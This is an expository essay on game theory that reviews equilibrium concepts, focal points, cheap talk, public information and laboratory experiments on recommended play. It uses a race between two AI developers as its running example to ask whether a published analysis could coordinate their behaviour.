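*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presents a computer strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The strategy is so close to minimax that even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of the larger compulsory bet per game, averaged over both seats. The researchers put it on a website where anyone could look up how it plays. Someone who studied it for years would still not know which cards the computer held or how its random choices would fall, and could gain almost nothing. However, the strategy is not designed to exploit a weak opponent's mistakes, so a player who knew those mistakes could win more by departing from it.

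### What the players must know

In matching pennies, the equilibrium prediction only just passes Nash's test. If B believes that A will toss her coin, he gets zero on average whether he shows heads, shows tails or tosses his own coin, so he has no reason either to depart from the prediction or to follow it. But if he always showed heads and A found out, she would stop tossing and show heads too.

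Van Damme describes Harsanyi's way around this. B's mixed strategy can represent A's uncertainty about what B will do, so B does not have to randomize. On this reading, the equilibrium is a prediction about what the players believe. A published forecast of "heads with probability one half" would then be correct if it matched A's belief, even if B had already decided on heads.

Aumann and Brandenburger, in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), worked out what two players must know for their beliefs to form an equilibrium. Each must know the other's payoffs, that the other is rational, and what the other expects him or her to do. Suppose A thinks B will show heads with probability 0.6, so she will show heads. If B knows her belief, her payoffs and that she is rational, he can be sure she will show heads, so he will show tails. If A knows the same things about B, she can be sure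 he will show tails, which contradicts her original belief. The players avoid such a contradiction only if each thinks the other will show heads with probability one half.

For two players, it is enough that each knows these facts about the other, and the facts need not be common knowledge. Three or more players must also start from the same prior probabilities, as in Aumann's earlier theorem, and their beliefs about one another's choices must be common knowledge.

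A publication could supply much of this knowledge, but reaching both players would not be enough. Each would also need to know that the other believed the published forecast, which is hard for a journal article to achieve.

In some games, players who have no such knowledge cannot acquire it by watching each other, as Foster and Young (2001) show in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. In their example, two players play matching pennies for treats instead of dollars. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. A and B play once a day, and neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

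Suppose first that they care only about today's treat. If A is confident that B will show tails, she shows tails. If B is good at predicting her, he expects this and shows heads, so her prediction is wrong. They could both predict well only if at least one of them was randomising, and a rational player randomises only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him. For example, if past play leads B to expect heads from A with probability 0.127, his tastes would have to make the two options equally good at exactly that probability. Past play can lead him to only finitely many predictions, but his liking for each treat could be any value in a range, so the probability of an exact tie is zero. So every day at least one of them predicts badly.

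Foster and Young's theorem covers players who also care about the future, whatever method they use to learn from observed play. It applies to two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the available actions and each payoff receives a small random change once, before play begins. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. The predictions are not necessarily always wrong, but Foster and Young say in their abstract that the predicted probability of some action differs substantially from the true one a positive fraction of the time.

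The theorem poses only a limited threat to published analyses. Its players fail to predict each other because they do not know each other's payoffs. In the version with dollars, where they know the game and its only equilibrium, Foster and Young see no conflict between rationality and prediction. An analyst who knew the players' true payoffs could remove the obstacle by publishing them, but publishing a guess would not remove it. The proof also assumes that players never accept even a small avoidable loss. Players content with almost the best payoff could randomise between options that are not exactly tied.

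An outside observer may predict play better than the players can. Foster and Young point out that their result concerns prediction by the players, and that average behaviour may still look regular to an observer. If each player assumes that the other will repeat his past frequencies and plays the best response, the long-run frequencies in games like matching pennies approach the equilibrium. An economist who forecast that each side would show heads about half the time would be right, even though the players kept misjudging each other from day to day.

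### When others foresee a change of mind

Nash tested a prediction by asking whether a player would gain by changing strategy while the others kept theirs. In 2000, Jean-Pierre Dupuy dropped the assumption that the others would keep theirs. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2019) explains the difference with a player called Mary, who picks strategy S after the others have correctly anticipated S. If she had picked T, the others would still have anticipated S in Nash's theory, but would have anticipated T in Dupuy's. Being known is therefore a stricter test of a prediction in Dupuy's theory, because the others would also have anticipated any change of mind.

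Under this idea, both developers pace in their prisoner's dilemma, whereas the usual analysis has both race. A developer that races gets at least 2, so it will not accept an outcome that gives it 0. This rules out one developer racing while the other paces. With only mutual pacing and mutual racing left, pacing guarantees a developer 4 and racing guarantees only 2. Fourny generalises this kind of reasoning to games in which players may not see one another's moves. If no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, at most one outcome survives, and no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. Some games have no surviving outcome, but there is always exactly one if the players move in turn and see every earlier move.

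Fourny's result does little to help an economist who wants to publish a forecast of mutual pacing. A published forecast stays the same whatever A decides. If B believes it and paces, A gets 5 by racing, so Nash's test is the right one. Perfect prediction would require B's expectation to change with A's decision, which is possible only if B observes A or reasons exactly as A does.

Fourny also describes a milder assumption, from Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, that players are "translucent", meaning that their decisions may partly leak. Suppose B intends to pace but will race if it finds out in time that A is racing. If q is the probability that B finds out in time when A races, racing gives A an expected payoff of 5 − 3q, compared with 4 for pacing. A will keep to the forecast of mutual pacing if it thinks q is above one third.

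## How a published analysis can change beliefs, payoffs or rules

In the stag hunt, a forecast of mutual pacing would still hold if the players knew about it, and so would a forecast of mutual racing. Nash's test therefore does not show which outcome a published paper would bring about. That depends on how readers use the paper, and there are four main possibilities.

| What publication does | What changes |
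|---|---|
| Leads the players to expect one of several equilibria | How they play, but not the game |
| Gives them new information about payoffs or risks | The game, because it includes what the players know |
| Reveals a move, or a way for a player to commit itself | The game, because players gain information or new actions |
| Persuades an outsider to change the rules | Usually the game, through its payoffs or actions |

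### How confident a developer must be

Suppose a developer gets *a* if both pace, *b* if it paces alone, *c* if it races alone and *d* if both race. If it thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, it expects *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* from pacing and *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d* from racing. Pacing is therefore a best response when

*p*(*a* − *c*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*).

Here *a* − *c* is what the developer gains by pacing if its rival paces, and *d* − *b* is what it loses by pacing if its rival races. In a stag hunt both are positive, and the condition becomes

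*p* ≥ (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

With the payoffs used so far, *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2, the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds, as before. If a paper raises A's estimate of the chance that B will pace from 60 to 70 per cent, A should switch from racing to pacing. If it raises the estimate from 20 to 60 per cent, A should keep racing, even though this change is much larger.

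In the prisoner's dilemma, *c* is 5, so *a* − *c* is −1 and the formula would require a probability of 2, which is impossible. So in this game, a paper that changes only what the developers expect of each other cannot give either of them a reason to pace.

### Pointing to one equilibrium

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such a solution a focal point, meaning one that stands out to each person and that each expects to stand out to the others.

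Focal points can work even when people want different outcomes. In another of Schelling's puzzles, three people, called A, B and C, each had to write down the three letters in some order. If all three lists matched, the person whose letter came first would get $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Otherwise nobody would get anything. Alphabetical order was chosen by 9 of the 12 people in A's position, 10 of the 12 in B's and 14 of the 16 in C's, although it gave C the smallest prize. About 55 per cent of random trios with one person from each position would have agreed on alphabetical order, whereas people choosing at random would have agreed on any order only once in 36 tries. Schelling described his samples as unscientific, but the difference is large.

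When no outcome stands out, an outsider can draw attention to one. Schelling's example is a bystander who starts directing cars in a traffic jam. He has no authority, but even the drivers he holds back do better by following his signals than by staying in the jam. An economist who publishes a paper recommending mutual pacing might make that outcome stand out for the developers in the same way.

An economist would find it harder to coordinate people by publishing a recommendation if other economists were recommending something else. When Schelling asked people to choose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. A dozen papers that each proposed a different speed limit for AI development might leave developers as uncertain as before.

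Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, doubt that focal points matter much in small groups, because people can usually talk. Two people who talk can pick a restaurant they both like, whereas the restaurant that stands out may be a bad one by the station. But competitors are not always free to talk, and Farrell and Rabin mention that antitrust law discourages rivals from discussing prices. A published analysis could matter more then, since each company can read it without contacting the other.

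The mediator in Aumann's correlated equilibrium can sometimes achieve more than a publication can. In the game of chicken described earlier, her private advice to each developer gave each an average payoff of 5. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, notes that a Nash equilibrium is the special case of correlated equilibrium in which the players' strategies are statistically independent. Private advice makes the strategies depend on each other.

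If the mediator publishes her advice, each developer knows what she told the other, so both will follow it only if it is a Nash equilibrium. Tossing a coin in public to decide which developer races alone would give each 4.5 on average. The mixed equilibrium gives each about 4.67, and no public advice can give both more. In the stag hunt, she loses nothing by publishing her advice, because the best outcome for both developers is already a Nash equilibrium.

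### Promises and disinterested advice

The developers might not need an economist if B could promise to pace. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Aumann argued that such a promise may carry no information. Farrell and Rabin present his example using two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. By the formula above, each should hunt stag only if she is at least seven-eighths sure that the other will.

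Suppose Artemis promises to hunt stag. If she means it, she wants Calliope to hunt stag too, because she will get 9 instead of 0. If she plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she will get 8 instead of 7. She would make the promise in either case, so Calliope learns nothing from it. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

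Farrell and Rabin distinguish two reasons to believe a statement about the speaker's plans. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to follow through once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Artemis's promise is self-committing but not self-signalling. A promise to pace in the prisoner's dilemma is neither.

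B's promise to pace in the developers' stag hunt has the same weakness as Artemis's promise. If B planned to race, it would still promise to pace, because it gets 3 if A paces and only 2 if A races. This would change if racing alone were worth only 1, perhaps because the lone racer would take all the blame for an accident. A developer that planned to race would then want its rival to race too, so it would have no reason to promise to pace.

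Farrell and Rabin accepted the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still help the hunters a good deal. Farrell had earlier suggested that it matters when the speaker decides. If Artemis has already chosen rabbits, her promise is worthless. If she chooses after making the promise and thinks Calliope believed her, her best choice is to keep it.

Harsanyi, by contrast, changed his theory because of Aumann's argument. He and Selten had used two criteria for choosing among equilibria. Payoff dominance selects an equilibrium that is better for everyone. In a symmetric game with two actions, risk dominance selects the action that does better against a rival equally likely to take either. Charness reports that by 1995 Harsanyi had decided to rely on risk dominance alone. In the developers' stag hunt, risk dominance selects racing, because pacing is worthwhile only if the rival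 is at least two-thirds likely to pace. Charness and others have since tested Aumann's argument in the laboratory.

Aumann's objection depends on the speaker having a stake in what the listener does. An economist with no such stake has no motive to mislead A about B. But she probably doesn't know B's plans either, so A may learn no more about them from her paper than from B's promise. Like the bystander in the traffic jam, she can still influence both developers by giving them the same suggestion, without knowing what they had intended to do.

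A does best to follow the paper's suggestion if A thinks B is likely enough to follow it too. Suppose that before the paper came out, A thought B would pace with probability 0.4. A now thinks B will follow the paper with probability *q* and otherwise behave as before, so the chance that B paces is 0.4 + 0.6*q*. Pacing is A's best choice once this chance exceeds two thirds, which happens when *q* is above about 0.44. A can therefore doubt that B will follow the paper and still do best by pacing. B has to make a similar judgement about A.

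Economists who write about AI usually care what happens. An economist who fears a disaster wants both developers to pace, and might predict that they will even if she expects a race. An economist who works for A has a reason to persuade B to pace, whatever A intends to do. B would be right to discount such forecasts, just as Calliope discounts Artemis's promise. But B can check the mathematics to confirm that mutual pacing is an equilibrium of the economist's model, without having to trust her.

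### New information about payoffs and risks

According to the official background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize, which Schelling shared with Aumann, Schelling drew attention away from zero-sum games and towards situations that mix conflict with common interest. In a later preface to his book, Schelling recalled a comment from John Strachey, a former British Labour minister who was writing about arms control. Strachey told him that, before reading the book, he had not understood that conflict and common interest could be inseparable parts of one situation. A government that mistakes its rivalry for a zero-sum game will see no reason to seek an agreement that benefits both sides. An analysis that corrects the mistake changes what the government believes about the payoffs.

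New information about risk can turn one kind of game into another. Suppose the developers are in the prisoner's dilemma, and a paper shows that racing carries a risk of accident that neither had considered. Let *L* be the expected accident loss to a developer that races, and assume for simplicity that its rival bears none of it. Racing alone is now worth 5 − *L*, and racing together is worth 2 − *L* to each.

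| Expected loss *L* | The game after publication |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Still a prisoner's dilemma |
| Between 1 and 2 | A stag hunt, in which a developer should pace if it thinks its rival will pace with probability at least 2 − *L* |
| More than 2 | Pacing is dominant |

When *L* is 1.5, for example, each developer should pace if it thinks its rival is at least as likely to pace as to race. A reassuring paper could also change the game. If developers who believed that *L* was 1.5 learned that it was only 0.5, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma.

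The information has to reach both developers. If only A reads that *L* is 1.5, B still thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. A expects B to race, so it races too, because it would get 0.5 by racing and 0 by pacing.

Even when a published estimate reaches everyone, readers may rely on it too much. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) shows that this can happen even when everyone is rational. Suppose many firms each decide how much to spend on a safeguard. Each wants to spend the right amount, which nobody knows exactly, but also wants to spend about as much as the others do. A published study puts the right amount at $10 million, while one firm's own research, which the others cannot see, puts it at $20 million. If the two estimates are equally reliable, the firm's best guess of the right amount is $15 million.

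The firm must also guess what the others will spend. It knows they have read the $10 million figure, but it doesn't know what their own research shows. If they give equal weight to the study and to their own research, the firm should expect them to spend $12.5 million on average. If it cares equally about being right and about matching the others, it will spend $13.75 million, halfway between that figure and its own estimate of $15 million. But the other firms reason the same way and move towards the published figure, which gives this firm a reason to move closer to it too. In equilibrium it spends about $13.3 million.

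In general, let *r* be the weight that firms put on matching each other, *α* the precision of the published estimate and *β* the precision of each private one. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate's errors. A firm that cared only about being right would give the published estimate a weight of *α*/(*α* + *β*). Morris and Shin find that in equilibrium the weight is

*α* / (*α* + *β*(1 − *r*)).

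In the example, where *α* = *β* and *r* = 1/2, firms give the published estimate a weight of two thirds, although its accuracy justifies only one half. Any error in it affects every firm's spending. Matching the others is zero-sum in the model, so firms as a whole gain only from spending closer to the right amount. If *r* is above one half and the firms' private information is good enough, a more precise published estimate can therefore leave them worse off on average.

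Central banks wondered whether they should publish less. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that Morris and Shin's result favours transparency, because more public information is good except in very special circumstances. The formulas in Morris and Shin's paper support him. Whatever the value of *r*, a small improvement in the published estimate can do harm only if private estimates are more than eight times as precise. When the two are equally precise and *r* is one half, publication cuts the firms' average squared error by 44 per cent. The cut would have been 50 per cent if the firms had given the study only the weight its precision justified.

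The overreaction also depends on the firms wanting to act alike. Morris and Shin find that people who prefer to act differently from others, like drivers avoiding a crowded road, give too much weight to their private information instead. Angeletos and Pavan (2007) extend the analysis to a broader class of economies in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*. There, too, people respond more to public information when they have more reason to act alike.

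### Revealing a move or a commitment

In both games, each developer chooses without seeing the other's choice. Suppose instead that B moves first and cannot change its choice, and that a published report reveals that choice to A. In the stag hunt, if A sees that B has paced, A will pace too, because it gets 4 by pacing and 3 by racing. B can foresee this, so it paces. In the prisoner's dilemma, the report does not help, because A still gets 5 by racing after B has paced.

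A conditional commitment would help in the prisoner's dilemma. If A could bind itself to copy whatever B did, B would get 4 by pacing and 2 by racing, so B would pace and A would follow. This is a different game, because A has an action missing from the original table. An economist who thought of a way to make such a commitment could change the game by publishing it, provided A could use it.

A must also convince B that the commitment is real, which Schelling pointed out takes evidence as well as words. A person can send a signed cheque by post but cannot prove over the telephone that a cheque is signed. Schelling also recalled the physicist Leo Szilard's argument that a country might benefit from giving foreign spies immunity from prosecution. If the country is not preparing a surprise attack, spies may be the only people who can convince its enemy of that. An inspector whom both developers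 trusted could provide similar evidence by publishing what she found at each company.

Revealing people's actions can also expose them to pressure. Schelling explained that the secret ballot makes bribes unreliable and threats useless because a voter cannot prove how she voted. If officials published every ballot, bribes and threats could work. An analyst can sometimes avoid such problems by publishing less. Schelling mentioned companies that gave their trade secrets to a statistical bureau because it had promised to publish only totals and averages and to destroy the individual figures.

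### Persuading outsiders to change the rules

An analysis can also affect players who never read it, if someone with power over them does. A regulator who reads about the prisoner's dilemma could fine any developer that races. In the earlier example, a fine of 3 made pacing the dominant strategy. Economists sometimes design the rules themselves. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, compares those who design markets for electricity or kidneys to engineers rather than to theorists who explain what they observe.

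Some new rules work without changing anyone's payoffs. Schelling discussed daylight saving time. A majority may want to do everything an hour earlier, but they cannot easily arrange it themselves because each person's timetable depends on everyone else's. Once a law moves the clocks, everyone follows, and the minority who opposed the change find it just as hard to organise a return to the old hours. The law can work without penalties because it selects one of several equilibria, as a focal point does. For the same reason, an official recommendation to pace might be enough in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

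An analyst may also fail to persuade the people who make the rules. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009), in *How and Why Theories Matter*, report that about a third of the members of the American Economic Association signed a statement opposing the Smoot-Hawley tariff. President Hoover signed the tariff into law anyway. Even when an analyst succeeds, a new rule takes time, and developers who expect it may hurry to finish before it applies.

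### Is this performativity?

Many of these effects fall under what the sociologists Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie call performativity, the idea that economics helps to create the economy it describes. MacKenzie distinguishes three degrees. Performativity is "generic" if people in the economy use a theory, "effective" if their use of it changes the economy, and "Barnesian", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, if the change makes the economy more like the theory. He also allows for counterperformativity, in which using a theory makes the economy less like the theory. His best-known case study is of a formula for pricing options.

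The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, and Mäki argues that the sociologists have misused it. Austin applied it to sentences such as "I promise to pay you". Saying this in suitable circumstances is itself the promise, not a cause of it. Publishing an economic model does not create a market in this way, because people have to read the model, believe it and act on it, and any of these steps may fail. By Mäki's standard, a legislature's vote for a fine on racing is performative in Austin's sense, while the economist's paper that persuaded the legislature is only one of the causes of the fine.

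Francesco Guala compared economics to a priest who pronounces a couple married, because economics can act as a norm for behavior. Mäki replied that the priest's words make the couple married, whereas a model of selfish people does not make anyone selfish, though it may encourage them to be. Guala (2015) answered in *Performativity Rationalized* that performative utterances mainly coordinate people by changing their beliefs, and that theories can do the same. On this view, the priest's words would matter because everyone present now expects the couple, and one another, to behave differently.

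In the stag hunt, a paper that leads both developers to expect pacing coordinates them much as Guala describes. Whether the paper counts as performative in Austin's sense makes no difference to what they do. Mäki's distinction is still useful for judging evidence, because anyone who claims that a paper changed an industry needs to show that people in the industry learned of it and acted on it.

Nicolas Brisset accepts that theories can be performative, but argues that some give people nothing observable to guide their actions and that existing institutions may block others. In his view, a theory is performative only if it implies a regular pattern of behaviour that coordinates people, so that it can become a convention in David Lewis's sense, which people follow because they expect others to. "Both developers will pace" could become a convention in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's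 dilemma, where each developer would do better by racing even if it expected the other to pace.

In *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*, Ortmann tries to end the confusion with a new classification. Ortmann objects that MacKenzie's first two categories are hard to separate, since traders change a market as soon as they start using a different model. Ortmann calls performativity generic if a scientist's statement has any effects, reflexive if the effects make the statement more or less accurate, and constitutive if the statement itself creates what it refers to, as a promise does. Reflexive performativity includes both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. For example, if an epidemiologist announces that infections are rising and people stay at home, the announcement may become false.

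### Can a false theory make itself true?

Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton disagree with Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss about whether a false theory can become true by changing the world. According to Ferraro and colleagues' summary, Felin and Foss argue that it cannot, because reality is objective and human nature is not very malleable. Ferraro and colleagues reply that some theories can, but only if people know the theory and are able to act on it, they change their practices or institutions to fit it, and its supporters have the power to bring those changes about. Ferraro and colleagues concede that a theory of perfectly rational people would not give its readers unlimited powers of calculation.

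In an example from work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, the managers of a few large firms believe that their market is fully competitive, so each firm produces as though it could not affect the price. Together the firms drive the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, as the theory of competitive markets predicts.

Suppose again that Cournot's two mineral springs face a price of 12 minus total sales and that production is free, so the owners sell 4 units each in equilibrium. If each believes that his own sales cannot affect the price, he will want to sell more as long as the price is above zero. They might end up selling 6 units each at a price of zero. The theory's prediction about the price would then be correct, even though each owner's sales would still affect the price.

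But its assumption would still be false. If one owner cut his sales from 6 to 3, the price would rise to 3 and he would earn 9 instead of nothing. The false belief can last only as long as neither owner tries this. The springs example supports Felin and Foss if they mean that believing a false assumption does not make it true. It also supports Ferraro and colleagues' claim that a theory can bring about the outcome it predicts. An economist who looked only at the price would find that the theory fitted perfectly. She would have to see what happened when one owner sold less to discover the mistake.

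## Laboratory experiments on telling players the theory

In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell some players the theory but not others and compare how they play, which is rarely possible in a real industry. The experimenter also pays the players, so they have little reason to argue about which game they are in. Some experimenters have recommended an action to players, and others have taught them the reasoning behind an equilibrium. Separate studies compare people who have studied economics with people who have not.

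### Recommending a worse equilibrium

In *How effective is advice from interested parties?*, Kuang, Weber and Dana (2007) had 38 students at two universities in Pittsburgh play a game in which two players earn money only if they choose the same letter. Each player gets 6 points if both choose *a*, 5 if both choose *b* and 4 if both choose *c*, with each point worth 50 cents. All three matches are Nash equilibria. All 20 students who started without advice chose *a*. Of the 18 who started with a recommendation from the experimenter to choose *b*, 9 did.

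If a player is sure that her partner will choose either *a* or *b*, she should follow this advice only if she thinks the chance of *b* is at least 6/11, or about 55 per cent. The recommendation apparently made half the students that confident, although both players earn less when they choose *b* than when they choose *a*. It also lowered average earnings. When players split evenly between *a* and *b*, randomly matched partners make different choices half the time, and they earn an average of 2.75 points instead of the 6 they would earn if everyone chose *a*.

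Kuang and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments with similar results. In *Credible assignments in coordination games* (van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, 1992), 48 per cent of players followed a recommendation to play a worse equilibrium of a similar game. In *Equilibrium selection in experimental games with recommended play* (Brandts and Macleod, 1995), 31 per cent did.

Brandts and Macleod also recommended some equilibria that are not "perfect", meaning that they stop being equilibria if there is a small chance of mistakes. For example, a player may earn the same from two actions if her partner plays as predicted, but less from the recommended action if her partner makes a mistake. Players did not follow these recommendations. A published equilibrium of this kind would satisfy Nash's definition, but its readers would have a good reason to do something else.

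### Who gives the advice

According to the argument in the previous section, B should discount advice from an economist who works for A. Kuang and colleagues tested this by adding a third player, who made no choice but earned 5 points if the other two both chose *b*. In one version the third player gave the advice, and in another a student with no stake in the game did. The table shows choices in the first round.

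| Source of the advice to choose *b* | Players | Chose *b* | Groups in which both chose *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 18 | 61% | 33% |
| The third player | 32 | 63% | 31% |
| A neutral student | 32 | 81% | 75% |

Most players chose *b* even without advice, probably because they wanted the third player to earn something. Advice to choose *b* barely raised that share when it came from the third player, but raised it by 20 percentage points when it came from a neutral student. Two of the six neutral students the researchers consulted recommended *a*, and 95 per cent of the players who received that advice followed it.

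The evidence against interested advice is weaker than the table suggests. The samples are small, and the difference between the two kinds of advice is barely significant at the usual level on a one-sided test. In another session, 18 students played first without advice and then with the third player's advice, and the share choosing *b* rose from 61 to 83 per cent. Kuang and colleagues excluded such second-round choices from their main comparison because the order of play affected the results. People who have already struggled to coordinate may be more willing to accept advice from anyone, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

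### Recommending a better but riskier equilibrium

*Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* describes an experiment with a version of the stag hunt. Most players failed to reach the better equilibrium on their own, but most reached it every time when they received an assignment, a non-binding message about what each should do. It made no difference whether the assignment was common knowledge or only "almost" common knowledge. Devetag and colleagues also found that players could follow shared advice without a public announcement.

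Advice of this kind does not always work so well. Kuang and colleagues mention two examples. In a game where each generation of players depends on the next, about 30 to 46 per cent of players followed advice to take a cooperative but risky action. In the other game, everyone's earnings depend on whoever makes the least effort. Players who had finished it advised their successors to aim for the best equilibrium, and about 43 per cent of the successors did so.

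The number of players matters in the second of these games, because one doubter can spoil the outcome for everyone. If each player independently follows the advice with probability 0.9, a player with one partner can be 90 per cent sure that her partner will follow it, but a player with seven partners can be only about 48 per cent sure that all of them will. A recommendation to pace might therefore persuade two AI developers but fail with eight.

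Messages between the players can help too, despite Aumann's argument about the hunters' promises. Charness tested that argument, and Weber and colleagues ran another experiment with non-binding messages. According to Kuang and colleagues' review, players in both experiments chose the better but riskier action significantly more often after messages favouring it.

Advice is harder to use when each player can gain by leaving the effort to others. In *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games*, Seely, Van Huyck and Battalio (2005) had players contribute repeatedly to a common fund. Non-binding assignments could raise efficiency, but it was difficult to find one that would lead to the efficient outcome and that players would follow.

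### Recommending different actions to each player

*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) tested Aumann's correlated equilibrium by having 192 people, mostly undergraduates in Pittsburgh, play chicken with private recommendations. Players got 7 points each if both gave way and nothing if both held firm. If only one held firm, that player got 9 and the other got 3.

Each player played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. The experimenters announced how often the computer would draw each pair of recommendations, and each player then saw only their own recommendation. The instructions did not claim that following the recommendations would be profitable. The experimenters used a quiz to check that players knew they could ignore the recommendations.

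Each group received recommendations from one of four schemes. The table's last column gives the share of choices that would have matched the recommendations by chance if players had ignored them and played the mixed Nash equilibrium.

| What the scheme recommends | Is it an equilibrium? | Average payoff if both follow | Share who followed | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holds firm, or both give way, with each of the three outcomes equally likely | Yes | 6.33 | 73.3% | 53.1% |
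| One holds firm and the other gives way | Yes | 6 | 67.2% | 50.0% |
| One holds firm (80%), or both do (20%) | Yes | 4.8 | 54.1% | 48.3% |
| Both give way (80%), or one holds firm (20%) | No | 6.8 | 59.9% | 58.0% |

The last column is needed because even a player who ignores the advice will often follow it by chance. If some players always obeyed and the rest used the mixed equilibrium, the observed shares would imply that about 43 per cent obeyed under the first scheme, 34 per cent under the second, 11 per cent under the third and 5 per cent under the fourth. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the last two schemes had little influence.

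The fourth scheme fails because players can gain by disobeying it. A player told to give way knows there is an eight-in-nine chance that the other player was told the same. If the other player follows the advice, she expects 6.56 points from giving way and 8 from holding firm. Players seem to have noticed this, because by the last five rounds with recommendations they followed only 50.8 per cent of them, even though they would have earned the highest payoff if everyone had obeyed.

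The third scheme is more of a problem for the theory. A player who expects the other to obey should obey too. If she is told to hold firm, she can then expect 6 points from doing so and 5.67 from giving way. If she is told to give way, she gets 3 points by doing so and none by holding firm. Yet over the 20 rounds, players did not follow either recommendation significantly more often than the mixed equilibrium predicts. When both players follow this scheme, they average 4.8 points, compared with 5.4 in the mixed equilibrium. A player who notices this may doubt that the other will obey, and if she doubts it enough, she should disobey too.

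Players mostly ignored recommendations that were not equilibria, as well as an equilibrium with poor payoffs. Kuang and colleagues' students followed advice more often, with half of them accepting a worse equilibrium. This may be because a player in their game who fails to coordinate with her partner gets nothing, and the recommended outcome was only one point worse than the best one. In the game of chicken, players who ignored the advice could still expect to earn more than if both players had followed it.

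Even the good recommendations did not clearly raise the payoffs of Duffy and Feltovich's players. They averaged 5.39 points without recommendations and 5.44 under the first scheme, far below the 6.33 they could have averaged if everyone had followed the recommendations. They averaged 5.65 under the second scheme, which in theory yields less than the first. Average payoffs did not differ significantly among the four schemes.

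### Doubt, fairness and public advice

Players may ignore a recommendation because they doubt that the other player will follow theirs or because they dislike the outcome. In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) used computer opponents to separate these explanations. In their version of chicken, following the recommendations would earn each player an average of about 31 points, compared with about 20 in the mixed equilibrium. According to Duffy and Feltovich, people in the main treatment followed roughly 80 per cent of the recommendations. Cason and Sharma nevertheless concluded that players were reluctant to follow some of them.

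When players faced computers programmed to obey every recommendation, they followed their own recommendations, as the theory of correlated equilibrium predicts. They also did so when another person received the computer's earnings, so dislike of what an opponent would earn does not explain why players had disobeyed recommendations when facing human opponents. They had disobeyed because they were unsure what those opponents would do. An economist who publishes a recommendation to two developers faces the same difficulty, because she cannot promise either of them that the other will follow it.

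Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) found in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* that dislike of the outcome can affect whether players follow recommendations when the payoffs are very unequal. In their games, two players earned something only if they chose different actions, and one action paid more than the other. A computer randomly chose which player to advise to take the better-paid action, and advised the other player to take the worse-paid one. In one version the favoured player got 13 and the other got 1, and in another they got 13 and 7. The player with the worse recommendation could reduce both payoffs to zero by disobeying.

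Suppose a player dislikes falling behind, and each point by which she trails bothers her as much as losing *α* points of her own. Accepting 1 while the other player gets 13 is worth 1 − 12*α* to her, so she prefers zero for both if *α* is above 1/12. Accepting 7 is worth 7 − 6*α*, so she refuses only if *α* is above 7/6. Even a mild dislike of inequality can therefore lead her to disobey a recommendation to accept 1. Players nearly always followed favourable recommendations. As this model predicts, they disobeyed unfavourable ones more often when payoffs were more unequal or when they lost less by disobeying.

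Those players could tell from their own recommendation what the other had been told, as they could with published advice. *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) compared this arrangement with one in which some players could not tell what the other had been told. Its 96 participants played chicken for 20 rounds. Both players got 14 if both gave way and 2 if both held firm. If only one held firm, that player got 17 and the other got 11.

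In the public treatment, the computer always told one player to hold firm and the other to give way. In the private treatment, it sometimes told both to give way, so a player told to give way could not be sure what the other had been told. The researchers chose the payoffs so that players who followed either scheme would average 14 points. Players followed 78.4 per cent of recommendations in the public treatment and 71.9 per cent in the private one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

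Public advice looks somewhat better in this comparison after allowing for chance. Players who used the mixed equilibrium and ignored the advice would have matched about 50 per cent of the public recommendations and 58 per cent of the private ones. The clearest difference was among players told to give way, who obeyed 87.7 per cent of the time in the public treatment and 75.4 per cent in the private one. If the other player was going to obey, disobeying lost them 9 points in the public treatment but only 3 on average in the private one, so they had more to lose by ignoring public advice.

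Bone and colleagues' result does not weaken Aumann's case for private advice, because they deliberately removed the advantage of such advice. But Duffy and Feltovich left that advantage in place, and their players still did not earn more from the scheme that used it. Their result is mildly encouraging for a publication, which cannot keep its advice private.

### Teaching the reasoning

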